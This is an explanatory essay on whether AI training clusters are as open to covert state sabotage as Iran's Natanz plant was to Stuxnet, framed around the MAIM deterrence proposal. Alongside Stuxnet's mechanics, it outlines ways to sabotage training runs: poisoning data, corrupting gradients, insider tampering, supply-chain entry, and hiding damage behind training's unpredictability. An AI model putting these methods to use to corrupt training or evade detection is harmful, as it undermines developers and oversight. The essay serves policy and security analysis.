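# Are AI Training Clusters as Vulnerable to Covert Sabotage as Enrichment Plants?

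## What is the claim that AI projects can be sabotaged like Natanz?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal for deterrence between states that compete to build very powerful AI. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They claim that a state can sabotage a rival's AI project with relative ease, and that a government that knows this will hesitate to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly every intellectual task. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators saw normal readings.

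A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it might, for instance, develop missile defences good enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent. A state that loses control of one endangers everybody, itself included. Either way, fear gives rivals a motive to stop the project before it finishes, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests that the threat of intervention might be enough on its own. The name MAIM alludes to the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a rival's project rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, so the Iranian case is a strategic precedent for the proposal as well as a technical one.

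The idea is still being discussed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises American policymakers to use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how to intervene against a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and treats bombing as the last and most dangerous option.

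### What the two kinds of facility do

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most power reactors or about 90 percent for weapons. Operators feed uranium, as a gas, into fast-spinning centrifuges that push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many (164 at Natanz) into a cascade that enriches the gas in stages.

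A training cluster consists of thousands of AI chips that a fast network links together so that they can train one model. The model is, physically, a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a training run is the weeks or months of computation that adjust them. For a language model, one step of that computation goes roughly as follows. The cluster divides a batch of text among groups of chips. Using the current weights, the chips assign a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) and compare the result with the word that actually follows. The measure of error is the loss. If the model gave the correct word a probability *p*, the loss for that word is −ln *p*: about 0.7 when *p* is one half, about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The chips then work backwards through the model and calculate how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up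 slightly. Those slopes make up the gradient, and they give the direction in which each weight should change. Finally the groups of chips pool their gradients over the network, take the average and update the weights:

$$w_{new} = w_{old} - \eta \, g$$

Here *g* is the averaged gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Real training software adds refinements such as running averages of earlier gradients, but the cycle is the same. A long run repeats it many times while engineers watch the loss fall.

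A saboteur could exploit this arrangement because a wrong gradient from one chip enters the average and so reaches every copy of the model, and each later step builds on the resulting weights. The arrangement also lets engineers recover when something goes wrong by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state that they save at intervals. A centrifuge plant can't restore a shattered rotor this way and has to replace it.

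### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the means of stopping a project on a ladder, from the quietest to the most violent.

The lowest step is espionage. Intelligence agencies read a developer's workplace messages, hack its staff's phones and computers, and spy on its facilities. This doesn't slow the project, but it helps a government decide whether to attack and what to target. Hendrycks thinks such spying is easy. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he says that a single undisclosed flaw in the messaging service Slack would let China follow nearly everything at the leading American laboratories. He may well be right, but reading a company's messages is quite different from altering its training code, so the ease of espionage is only weak evidence that sabotage would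 be easy.

Covert sabotage comes next, and most of this comparison concerns it. The methods that *Superintelligence Strategy* names are these:

- using insiders, whether planted or extorted, to tamper with weights, with training data or with the factories that make AI chips;
- poisoning the training data, so that the model learns something its developer did not intend;
- corrupting weights and gradients during the run;
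- making chips fail more often, or disrupting the software that copes with faulty ones;
- undermining the cooling or the power supply.

The ladder also puts the theft of weights at this level, although a thief who copies a model leaves the original intact.

The Stuxnet comparison refers to one kind of covert sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, in which insiders tamper with the project's inputs or hackers quietly degrade the training process, so that the finished model is mediocre. The analogy is looser than it first appears, because Stuxnet broke machines, while this sabotage leaves the machines running and makes the product worse. Their suggestion of making chips fail more often is closer to what happened at Natanz, but it is a different attack with different effects, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

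Overt cyberattacks are the next step up from covert sabotage. The attacker disables a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, or deletes code, and accepts that the victim will know. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks presents disabling the power plant as less escalatory than a missile strike. The next step is kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on data centres or the plants that supply them, which the three authors call probably unnecessary. The highest step is broader hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens assets unrelated to AI.

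*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments should deliberately maintain this escalation ladder and that each side should know the other's readiness to use it, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the opening of a war. The paper also recommends that states build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing a situation the world might reach later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms.

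The proposal depends heavily on methods quieter than missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will improve monitoring and so make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also came to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government might believe a threat to spoil a training run, but it has more reason to doubt a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres, and more to fear if that threat is sincere.

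### Does unpredictable training hide an attack?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck, and so stay hidden, because training runs are non-deterministic and their outcomes are hard to predict even when no one interferes.

The premise is sound but limited. Thousands of chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the sums differ in their last digits. These differences grow over many training steps, so two runs with identical settings can end with different weights. Chips also fail, software has bugs, and the loss sometimes jumps for reasons that take engineers days to find. An engineer who sees a disappointing result therefore has many innocent explanations to check before suspecting foreign sabotage.

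But the same paper, in discussing export controls, stresses how predictable AI performance is. It reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and the model's scores on standard benchmarks, and cites scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation spent on it) that have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. If so, a developer can roughly predict what a run of a given size should produce, and a badly underperforming model would stand out. The two positions are compatible only within limits. Models scatter around the trend, so a modest loss of quality could go unnoticed, but a loss large enough to change the balance between two states would be much harder to miss. Unpredictability also affects the attacker, who cannot easily tell a run weakened by sabotage from one that would have disappointed anyway.

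### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of MAIM tend to conflate three claims: that a state can damage a rival's AI project, that it can do so secretly, and that it can do so reliably enough to deter the rival from pursuing such a project. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Few dispute that a state can damage an AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. These points about bombardment, stolen information and interrupted trade are relevant to whether a project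 is vulnerable, but they do not establish whether anyone can corrupt a training run unnoticed.

Secrecy needs its own evidence, and it can mean two things. An attacker may hide that an attack took place at all, as Stuxnet's makers did for a time, or may hide only who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage developers whether or not they could ever prove who did it. That answers the worry about anonymous attacks but does less for attacks that nobody notices, because a developer who blames a faulty chip has received no warning and has no reason to change course. Deterrence depends on developers expecting sabotage, so the threat has to be public even if the operation is secret. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* therefore advises the United States to make plain in advance how it will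 respond to a destabilising project.

Reliability is the most demanding of the three. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as one of several possible futures, perhaps the default one, and makes stability conditional on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough capability to sabotage it. Oscar Delaney specifies how much sabotage would be enough in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate. Taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, he breaks the argument into three premises: China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China attacks to prevent this, and the United States backs down. He counts the second as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months.

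Six months is a useful yardstick, but Delaney's premise is easier to satisfy than the claim about covert sabotage because he allows any method, from cyberattacks on training runs to nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere. A state might achieve the delay with missiles but not with malware. He also has no separate premise about technical effectiveness. He addresses it through the six-month condition and his warning that a determined United States might continue in hardened sites or spread its training over many locations. The comparison with Natanz is supposed to answer the narrower question of whether covert methods alone could delay a rival by six months.

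### Five measures for the comparison

Counting broken machines would understate sabotage of a training cluster relative to Natanz, because a training run can fail without any chip breaking. Five measures apply to both kinds of facility.

| Measure | What it asks | At an enrichment plant | At a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What stands between an attacker and the equipment or software that matters? | Isolated control systems, guarded halls, contractors | Company networks, staff accounts, suppliers of chips, software and data |
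| Damage per intrusion | How much does one successful entry destroy or spoil? | Centrifuges broken, enrichment lost | Chips disabled, computation wasted, model quality lost |
| Dwell time | How long does the operation run before someone discovers it? | Days to years of unexplained breakdowns | Days to months of unexplained faults or poor results |
| Recovery time | How long after discovery until the project regains its earlier position? | Time to clean the systems and replace machines | Time to clean the systems, replace parts and repeat lost training |
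| Certainty of effect | How sure can the attacker be, beforehand, of causing a delay that matters? | Depends on knowledge of the plant and its machines | Depends on knowledge of the run and of the developer's safeguards |

The measures interact differently at a training cluster and an enrichment plant. Suppose an intruder begins to corrupt a training run on day 20 and the engineers find out on day 50. If they still have a clean checkpoint from day 20, and can tell that it is clean, they lose thirty days of computation plus the time the repair takes. If they had found out on day 21, they would have lost one day plus the repair time, so dwell time determines most of the loss. At an enrichment plant, early discovery saves only the centrifuges that have not yet broken, and the length of the setback depends on the owner's stock of spares and capacity to build more.

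Certainty of effect matters most for deterrence, and it is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. An operation with a one-in-five chance of delaying a project by six months, and otherwise no effect, causes an average delay of 1.2 months. A spy agency might think that well worth attempting, but the same odds might not deter a government that believes superintelligence would decide its future.

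## Why was Natanz fragile, and what did Stuxnet cost Iran?

Stuxnet attacked centrifuges that were already breaking in large numbers. Up to ten percent of Iran's early model, the IR-1, failed each year in ordinary use, so a plant with 9,000 of them could lose as many as 900 a year. The malware probably destroyed about 1,000 more. Analysts still disagree about whether that delayed Iran's programme by two years or hardly at all, and Iran kept enriching uranium throughout.

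### A rotor close to its limit

A gas centrifuge spins a thin-walled tube, the rotor, inside a vacuum casing. The rotor contains uranium hexafluoride gas, whose heavier and lighter molecules differ in mass by less than one percent, so the rotor has to spin very fast to separate them. At the IR-1 centrifuge's design speed of about 1,064 revolutions a second, the rotor wall moves at 334 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound in air. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) attributes these figures to officials who followed Iran's programme.

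Nearly all of the rotor's mass sits in its wall, so its energy of motion is roughly

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

where *m* is the mass of the rotor and *v* the speed of the wall. At 334 metres per second, every kilogram of rotor carries about 56 kilojoules, as much as a one-tonne car at 38 kilometres an hour. The same motion strains the metal. In a thin spinning cylinder the tension in the wall is

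$$\sigma = \rho v^2$$

where ρ is the density of the metal. Neither the radius nor the thickness of the wall appears in the formula, because a thicker wall is stronger but also heavier and the two effects cancel. The only ways to gain safety are a better material or a lower speed. The IR-1 rotor is made of an aluminium alloy with a density of about 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, which breaks at a tension of around 560 megapascals. At design speed the tension is about 310 megapascals, and it reaches the breaking point at about 447 metres per second. That agrees with the limit of 440 to 450 that Albright and colleagues give. An IR-1 therefore tears itself apart if something makes it spin about a third too fast.

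Vibration can destroy a rotor well below that limit. The IR-1 rotor is made of four aluminium tubes joined by flexible steel bellows, and like any long, slender object it shakes violently at particular frequencies, called critical speeds. Its operating speed is above some of these, so it has to pass through them every time it starts or stops. The control-system analyst Ralph Langner notes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that it can break each time it does.

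A broken rotor can also wreck other centrifuges. Most of its energy turns into heat, creating a large pulse of hot gas that can travel down the connecting pipes. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that employed Albright and his co-authors, describes this pulse and notes that a plant's emergency system has only milliseconds to contain it.

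### Running a plant on machines that break

The IR-1 descends from a European design of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole and later sold. Albright and Walrond (2011) observe in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that even the Dutch original broke too often, and that Iran may never have mastered the very precise machining the parts need. For the failure rate of up to ten percent a year, Albright and colleagues cite officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. During the plant's first phase of operation, the share of crashed machines reached 20 percent.

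Iran responded partly by running the centrifuges more gently, often at 1,007 revolutions a second instead of 1,064. Langner thinks it also lowered the gas pressure inside them. Both measures reduce breakage, but they also reduce output. He estimates that an IR-1 at Natanz did at best half the work it could do in theory. Iran could make up for this by using more centrifuges, because it could manufacture IR-1s on an industrial scale, faster than they crashed.

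That solution needed a way to keep a cascade running while individual machines failed. The Cascade Protection System did this in two layers. In the first, each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves, one on each of the pipes that bring gas in and take the enriched and depleted streams out. When a machine began to shake, the system closed its valves, the machine ran down, and technicians replaced it while the rest of the cascade kept running. On operators' screens, the machine's dot changed from green to grey. Langner found grey dots in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008, so Iran evidently regarded them as unremarkable.

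The second layer dealt with a problem that the first created. Centrifuges in the same stage of a cascade share pipes, so if the system isolates several of them, the others receive too much gas, the pressure rises, and the rotors come under greater strain. Iran therefore fitted every stage with an exhaust valve. When the pressure passed a set threshold, the valve opened and released gas into emergency tanks until the pressure returned to normal.

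Langner shows a photograph of a cascade by Urenco, the European company whose technology Khan had copied. The cascade has no such valves and very little instrumentation. Natanz needed the valves and instruments to keep unreliable machines in production, but they also let anyone who controlled the protection system open or close thousands of valves by software.

### The first attack closed the valves

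The earliest known version of Stuxnet turned the protection system against the cascades. Somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody understood what it was until after the later version was discovered in 2010. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analyzed the early version in *Stuxnet 0.5*, published for the security company Symantec in 2013. They and Langner reconstruct the attack roughly as follows.

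1. The malware waited, for about a month in some cases, until the cascades were running steadily.
2. It recorded normal sensor readings. By Langner's account it stored 21 seconds of them and played these back in a loop for the rest of the attack, to the operators' screens and the plant's own alarm software alike.
3. It closed the isolation valves on most of the centrifuges in six of the 18 cascades that made up a module. The institute's reconstruction has 110 of the 164 machines in each cascade shut off and 54 still open, among them all 24 in the stage where fresh gas enters.
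4. Gas continued to flow in, with fewer machines to receive it, and the pressure rose. This lasted for up to about two hours, or until the pressure near the entry stage reached five times its normal value.
5. The malware opened other valves, which probably emptied the cascade into the emergency tanks, and went back to waiting.

The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure in the fourth step. Langner infers, with some stated uncertainty, that the malware falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the valve controllers read any pressure as normal. Symantec took one set of valves for shut-offs between stages, while Langner's consultancy, the Langner Group, takes them for the exhaust valves themselves. This disagreement affects the account of how the pressure rose, but not of why the attackers raised it.

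High pressure damages centrifuges because uranium hexafluoride turns solid when it is dense enough. The institute estimates that the normal pressure at an IR-1's wall is 20 to 30 torr (ordinary air pressure is 760) and that the gas solidifies at about 130 torr at room temperature. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, which is close to that point. An uneven crust on the wall unbalances the rotor, which may then wobble into its casing. The institute calculated that each affected cascade might lose up to 30 machines, or 18 percent, if those in the entry stage survived.

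Nobody has shown that it worked. The institute noticed that its 18 percent is close to Iran's early crash rate of up to 20 percent, and that output per machine fell sharply in late 2008, but it concedes that incompetent operation would explain the early crashes just as well. McDonald and colleagues call the outcome unclear and suspect that the attackers were dissatisfied, because they went on to try something else.

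### The second attack changed the speed

The version of Stuxnet that spread from 2009 targeted the centrifuges' frequency converters rather than the protection system. A frequency converter sets a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electric current. Stuxnet took over the controllers that operated these converters and changed the motors' speed about once a month, alternating between two patterns.

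In the first pattern, Stuxnet ordered the rotors to accelerate to 1,410 revolutions a second for 15 minutes, a wall speed of 443 metres per second, which is within the range where the aluminium fails. The rotors probably never reached that speed. Albright and colleagues worked out from the code that the speed rose by about 0.35 revolutions a second every second, or about 317 over 15 minutes. A rotor that started at 1,007 revolutions a second would have reached 1,324, and one that started at 1,064 would have reached 1,381. At 1,381, the tension in the wall is still about two thirds greater than normal, and the rotor may have passed through a further critical speed on the way up.

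The second pattern came about 27 days later. For 50 minutes the malware ordered the rotors to slow almost to a standstill, and then it returned them to normal speed. Langner thinks the rotors did nearly stop, and so passed through every critical speed twice. Albright and colleagues suspect that they slowed too gradually to get that far, losing fewer than 200 revolutions a second before the malware ordered them back to normal speed. On either view, some rotors would break and others would survive with damage.

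The speed attack used a simpler method of concealment than the first attack, and popular accounts often confuse the two. Langner stresses that the speed attack did not replay recorded readings. It suspended the controller's legitimate program, which normally refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory, so those values stayed as they were before the attack began. They looked right because a centrifuge's speed is constant in normal operation. The malware also switched off the warnings that the frequency converters would have sent.

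This was rather crude. An engineer who examined the controller closely would have found its program blocked for up to an hour at a time. Langner suggests that staff could even have heard 164 machines change pitch together if they had taken off their ear protection. Apparently nobody did, or nobody drew the right conclusion. Stuxnet went undiscovered for at least two and a half years after its first known copy, until a Belarusian antivirus company came across it outside Natanz.

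### Did the attackers want a slow decline?

Langner argues that the attackers deliberately kept the damage small, even though they controlled systems that could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. If they had let the gas solidify during the valve attack, every machine on an infected controller might have crashed, but the code monitored the cascades closely and stopped early. During the speed attack they left the protection system running, although they already had a small piece of code that could have disabled it. He concludes that Stuxnet was meant to shorten the life of the machines and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went to concealment.

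His second reason is that Iran could have replaced the centrifuges lost in a large breakdown. By his count, it was operating about 4,000 in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in reserve. Destroying the 4,000 would have revealed the attack and, he thinks, delayed Iran by no more than the two years he credits to Stuxnet. He mentions Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. But Iran's reserve may have been less useful than his count suggests. His total matches the number of machines installed at Natanz, so many of the spares were probably centrifuges that were already installed but not being fed gas, and some of those may have been idle because they didn't work.

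The code supports Langner's account of the first attack better than his account of the second. The institute takes the change of method as evidence that the attackers wanted to break more centrifuges than the valve attack could, and it describes the later damage as "destroying most of the centrifuges in each cascade". Langner himself says that by 2009 the attackers had become less worried about discovery. Albright and colleagues take a middle position. They say the monthly alternation of patterns looks more like a plan for disruption than for quick destruction, and that an attacker who had wanted to destroy the whole plant would have failed.

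Even slow attrition required exceptional knowledge of the target. Langner believes the attackers must have rehearsed on a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because an empty centrifuge reacts differently to changes in pressure and speed. The valve attack was fitted so closely to the plant that changing the number of machines or stages per cascade would have made it useless, and Iran later changed both. So the attackers had a detailed copy of the target, years of preparation and at least two methods, but still could not be sure of the result.

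### How many machines broke?

Most of the evidence of Stuxnet's damage comes from IAEA inspections meant to verify what Iran was doing with its uranium, not to detect sabotage. The agency's quarterly reports recorded a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009. Over the following months, its surveillance cameras filmed workers carrying out crates of broken equipment. Warrick (2011) reported in the *Washington Post* that Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges within six months and then brought in hundreds of new ones.

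Albright and colleagues put the number of centrifuges replaced at about 1,000. Many later accounts give the more exact figure of 984, which equals six cascades of 164 machines. That match suggests a fault in the control system, which would tend to affect whole cascades at once, unlike ordinary wear, but it doesn't prove that exactly six cascades failed. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 machines, in the plant's second module. Not all of these were necessarily broken, but the true loss could be well above 984. At the end of 2010, the Langner Group expected that Stuxnet had damaged many more.

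Stuxnet may also have damaged fewer centrifuges. Albright and colleagues considered whether the second module had simply received badly made centrifuges. They thought this unlikely, because it would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing, but they did not rule it out. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted, since Iran had never told the inspectors which ones it had. Langner says there is no public information on how many controllers the malware infected. The extent of the damage is therefore uncertain, but some damage is very probable, because President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

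Stuxnet may also have damaged centrifuges that survived the attack. Albright and Walrond calculated that the average IR-1 at Natanz produced 0.92 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment work) a year in early 2010 and 0.74 by August 2011, a fall of about a fifth. They mention Stuxnet as a possible cause, because rotors that had spun at the wrong speeds might wear out sooner. But by then many of the machines were nearly five years old, and Iran was bringing weaker cascades back into use, so one can't say how much of the decline Stuxnet caused.

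### How long was the delay?

The figure of one to two years is usually attributed to unnamed American officials, who published no calculation that others could check. Langner's two years is his own estimate. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011), an American research group, reports that the US government blamed technical problems at Natanz for leaving Iran three to five years away from a nuclear weapon. That estimate covers all the time remaining and does not separate out the delay Stuxnet caused.

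The inspectors' figures allow a rough check. The table shows how many cascades Iran was feeding with gas. The data come from Albright and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

| Date | Cascades receiving gas | Centrifuges in them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 4,592 |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 3,936 |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 3,772 |
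| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 3,936 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 3,772 |
| 20 February 2011 | 31 | 5,184 |

The number had been about 5,000 in the spring of 2009, so Iran needed somewhat more than a year and a half to return to that level. This is consistent with the official claim. It is also the way of counting that gives Stuxnet the most credit, because it attributes the whole decline to Stuxnet, including the part that came before the large breakage that winter.

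Between August 2009 and January 2010, the number of working machines at Natanz fell by 18 percent, but average output per machine rose from about 0.55 to 0.92 separative work units a year. Total output therefore rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,500 units a year. Albright and Walrond suggest that average output rose because the machines that kept running were mostly in the older module and had always been the better ones. A monthly chart of production at Natanz shows no obvious sign of Stuxnet, and by the end of October 2010 Iran had made a total of 2,152 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

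Sceptics build on this. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet achieved, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The Cato Institute, which quotes him, adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka goes further, calling the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and arguing that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her argument that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran on balance, by exposing weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

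Her point about hidden weaknesses is plausible, but growth in the stockpile does not show that the attack failed. That growth should be compared with what Iran would have produced without interference, and the plant was running far below its potential. If the 1,000 lost machines had worked as well as the survivors, they would have contributed about 900 units a year, roughly a quarter of the plant's output rate in early 2010. In a year without them, Iran would have lost about three months of production. That is a real delay, but well short of two years, and the estimate rests on the doubtful assumption that machines from the weaker module would have performed as well as the survivors.

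A shortage of materials might have made the loss more serious. In an article carried by PBS (2011), the institute estimated that Iran could build no more than 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total, because sanctions restricted its supply of items such as the special steel for the rotor's bellows. About 9,000 were in place and 2,000 more had broken, which left between 1,000 and 4,000 that Iran could still build. Under that limit, a broken centrifuge was partly a permanent loss, and losing 1,000 used up seven or eight percent of all the IR-1s Iran could ever make. The institute therefore believed that Iran was still adding to its uranium while running out of capacity to replace machines. The limit on replacements turned out to matter less than the estimate suggested. By 2025 about 15,000 centrifuges were operating at Natanz, many of them newer models.

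Together, these figures suggest that Stuxnet delayed uranium production by a few months and the plant's expansion by perhaps a year and a half. Stuxnet might or might not meet the six-month standard that Delaney sets for sabotage of an AI project, depending on which delay one counts.

### When the power goes out

Cutting the power is a much cruder way to break centrifuges, and it can work faster. Without electricity, the motors stop and the rotors slow down uncontrolled through their critical speeds. Albright and colleagues explain that a rotor that slows down while full of uranium hexafluoride can become unbalanced and crash, which is why safety systems are designed to empty the machines quickly. Those systems also need power. Batteries and generators can carry a plant through a grid failure, so the danger is losing the normal and emergency supplies together.

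That seems to have happened at Natanz in April 2021, when an explosion cut off electricity to the underground halls. Iran blamed Israel and acknowledged damage to its IR-1s, but no independent count of the broken machines became public.

The second case was larger and overt. On 13 June 2025 Israeli aircraft attacked the site and destroyed its substation, main power supply building, emergency power supply and backup generators. Three days later the IAEA reported no sign of a physical attack on the underground cascade hall, but warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. The BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in an interview the same day that the centrifuges had probably been "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether". Free Malaysia Today's *IAEA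 chief says most machines at Iran’s top nuclear site likely destroyed* (2025) puts their number at roughly 15,000, about fifteen times the usual estimate for Stuxnet.

Grossi's assessment was an engineering judgement, because his inspectors had not examined the hall. Later that week, the IAEA said new satellite images indicated that bombs had hit the underground halls directly after all. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) then confirmed that American aircraft had also struck Natanz. Any wreckage in the halls could therefore have come from the power cut, either set of bombs, or all three. Grossi's assessment is still good evidence that a sudden blackout can ruin a centrifuge plant, but it is much weaker evidence of how many machines this blackout destroyed.

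## Is a training cluster harder to get into than Natanz was?

A training cluster is probably easier to enter than Natanz was, and an attacker could rehearse against one far more cheaply. Staying inside may be harder, because AI engineers constantly rewrite the software that trains their models, whereas the controllers at Natanz had the same weaknesses for years.

### How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant

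Natanz had no direct connection to the internet, but engineers programmed its controllers by plugging in ordinary Windows laptops, some of which belonged to contractors. Langner argues that the attackers infected the contractors, whose security was weaker, instead of trying to break through the plant's own defences. The contractors then carried the malware past the guards on laptops and USB sticks and connected these to the most critical systems.

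The early version of Stuxnet, which closed valves, could hardly spread by itself. Someone had to install it on an engineer's computer or pass on an infected configuration file, which did nothing until an engineer opened it in Siemens's programming software. The 2009 version could copy itself across a local network and, by USB stick, to computers without that software. It used four Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Such flaws could sell for more than $100,000 each on the black market, according to *Stuxnet and the Impact on Accelerator Control Systems*, which Lüders wrote for the physics laboratory CERN. Langner suspects that the attackers needed the worm to spread by itself because they had lost their direct route to the plant's staff, or because the motor controls were maintained by outside firms whose computers they could not reach.

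Every copy of Stuxnet contained a log of the computers it had passed through. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) compared more than 2,000 files and traced the newer versions back to five Iranian organisations. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, where Iran had developed and tested the IR-1. The first infection came only hours after the attackers finished building the program on 22 June 2009, too soon for anyone to have delivered it by USB stick. Lüders considers a USB stick the most likely way in. Both could be right, since the attackers may have reached a contractor online and then used a stick or laptop to get the program into the plant.

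A human agent may also have helped, though accounts conflict. Zetter and Modderkolk's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019) reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who entered Natanz as a mechanic for a front company and supplied data that the attackers used to develop the malware. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead identified the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman with business in Iran and an Iranian wife, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One of the newspaper's sources said he had installed a water pump that contained the malware. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes Langner's objection that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", and notes that Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at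 the time, would not confirm the story. It is more credible that a Dutch-recruited agent was involved than that he carried in any particular thing these accounts describe.

### Ways into an AI developer

An AI developer has nothing like this isolation. Its engineers write training code on computers that are online all day. That code depends on open-source packages, which volunteers and other companies maintain and update. A developer that rents its cluster also has to trust the cloud operator's staff, who administer the machines. The chips, network cards and storage drives all run firmware, low-level software that their manufacturers supply. Finally, many employees can change the training code as part of their job, so an insider needs no break-in at all; in 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with a training project. (Someone who plants poisoned text on public web pages doesn't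 even need an insider.)

An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop can read a great deal, but usually has to get a change past code reviewers or obtain administrator rights before altering a training run. Unlike at Natanz, the attacker can try many routes from anywhere, without waiting for a contractor to visit.

The usual scale for measuring a developer's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level would probably stop:

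1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable state agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of those same agencies.

Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and it was clearly a top-priority operation. We can therefore infer from its success that Natanz was below level five, but not how well Natanz would have withstood a weaker attacker. Level five is also the relevant level for MAIM, because a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it powerless would use its best team.

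In 2024 there was no detailed standard for level five. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centres that could "plausibly thwart" operations at that level, including attacks by agencies whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It also says that a usable standard has to preserve researchers' productivity and allow for updates. That rules out copying Natanz, since a company that cut its researchers off from the internet and made them carry every change in by hand would fall behind its competitors.

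A published standard doesn't prove that anyone has met it. Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most laboratories is lax, but they favour MAIM, which works only if laboratories are vulnerable, so they have a stake in that conclusion. A company would be no more impartial about the safety of its own systems.

These levels are also hard to apply here because RAND designed them to prevent theft. Someone stealing a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, has to get two terabytes out, so a developer can make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves the cluster. That limit doesn't stop data going in, and sabotage may need only a small change. Strict control over who can access the system helps against both theft and sabotage.

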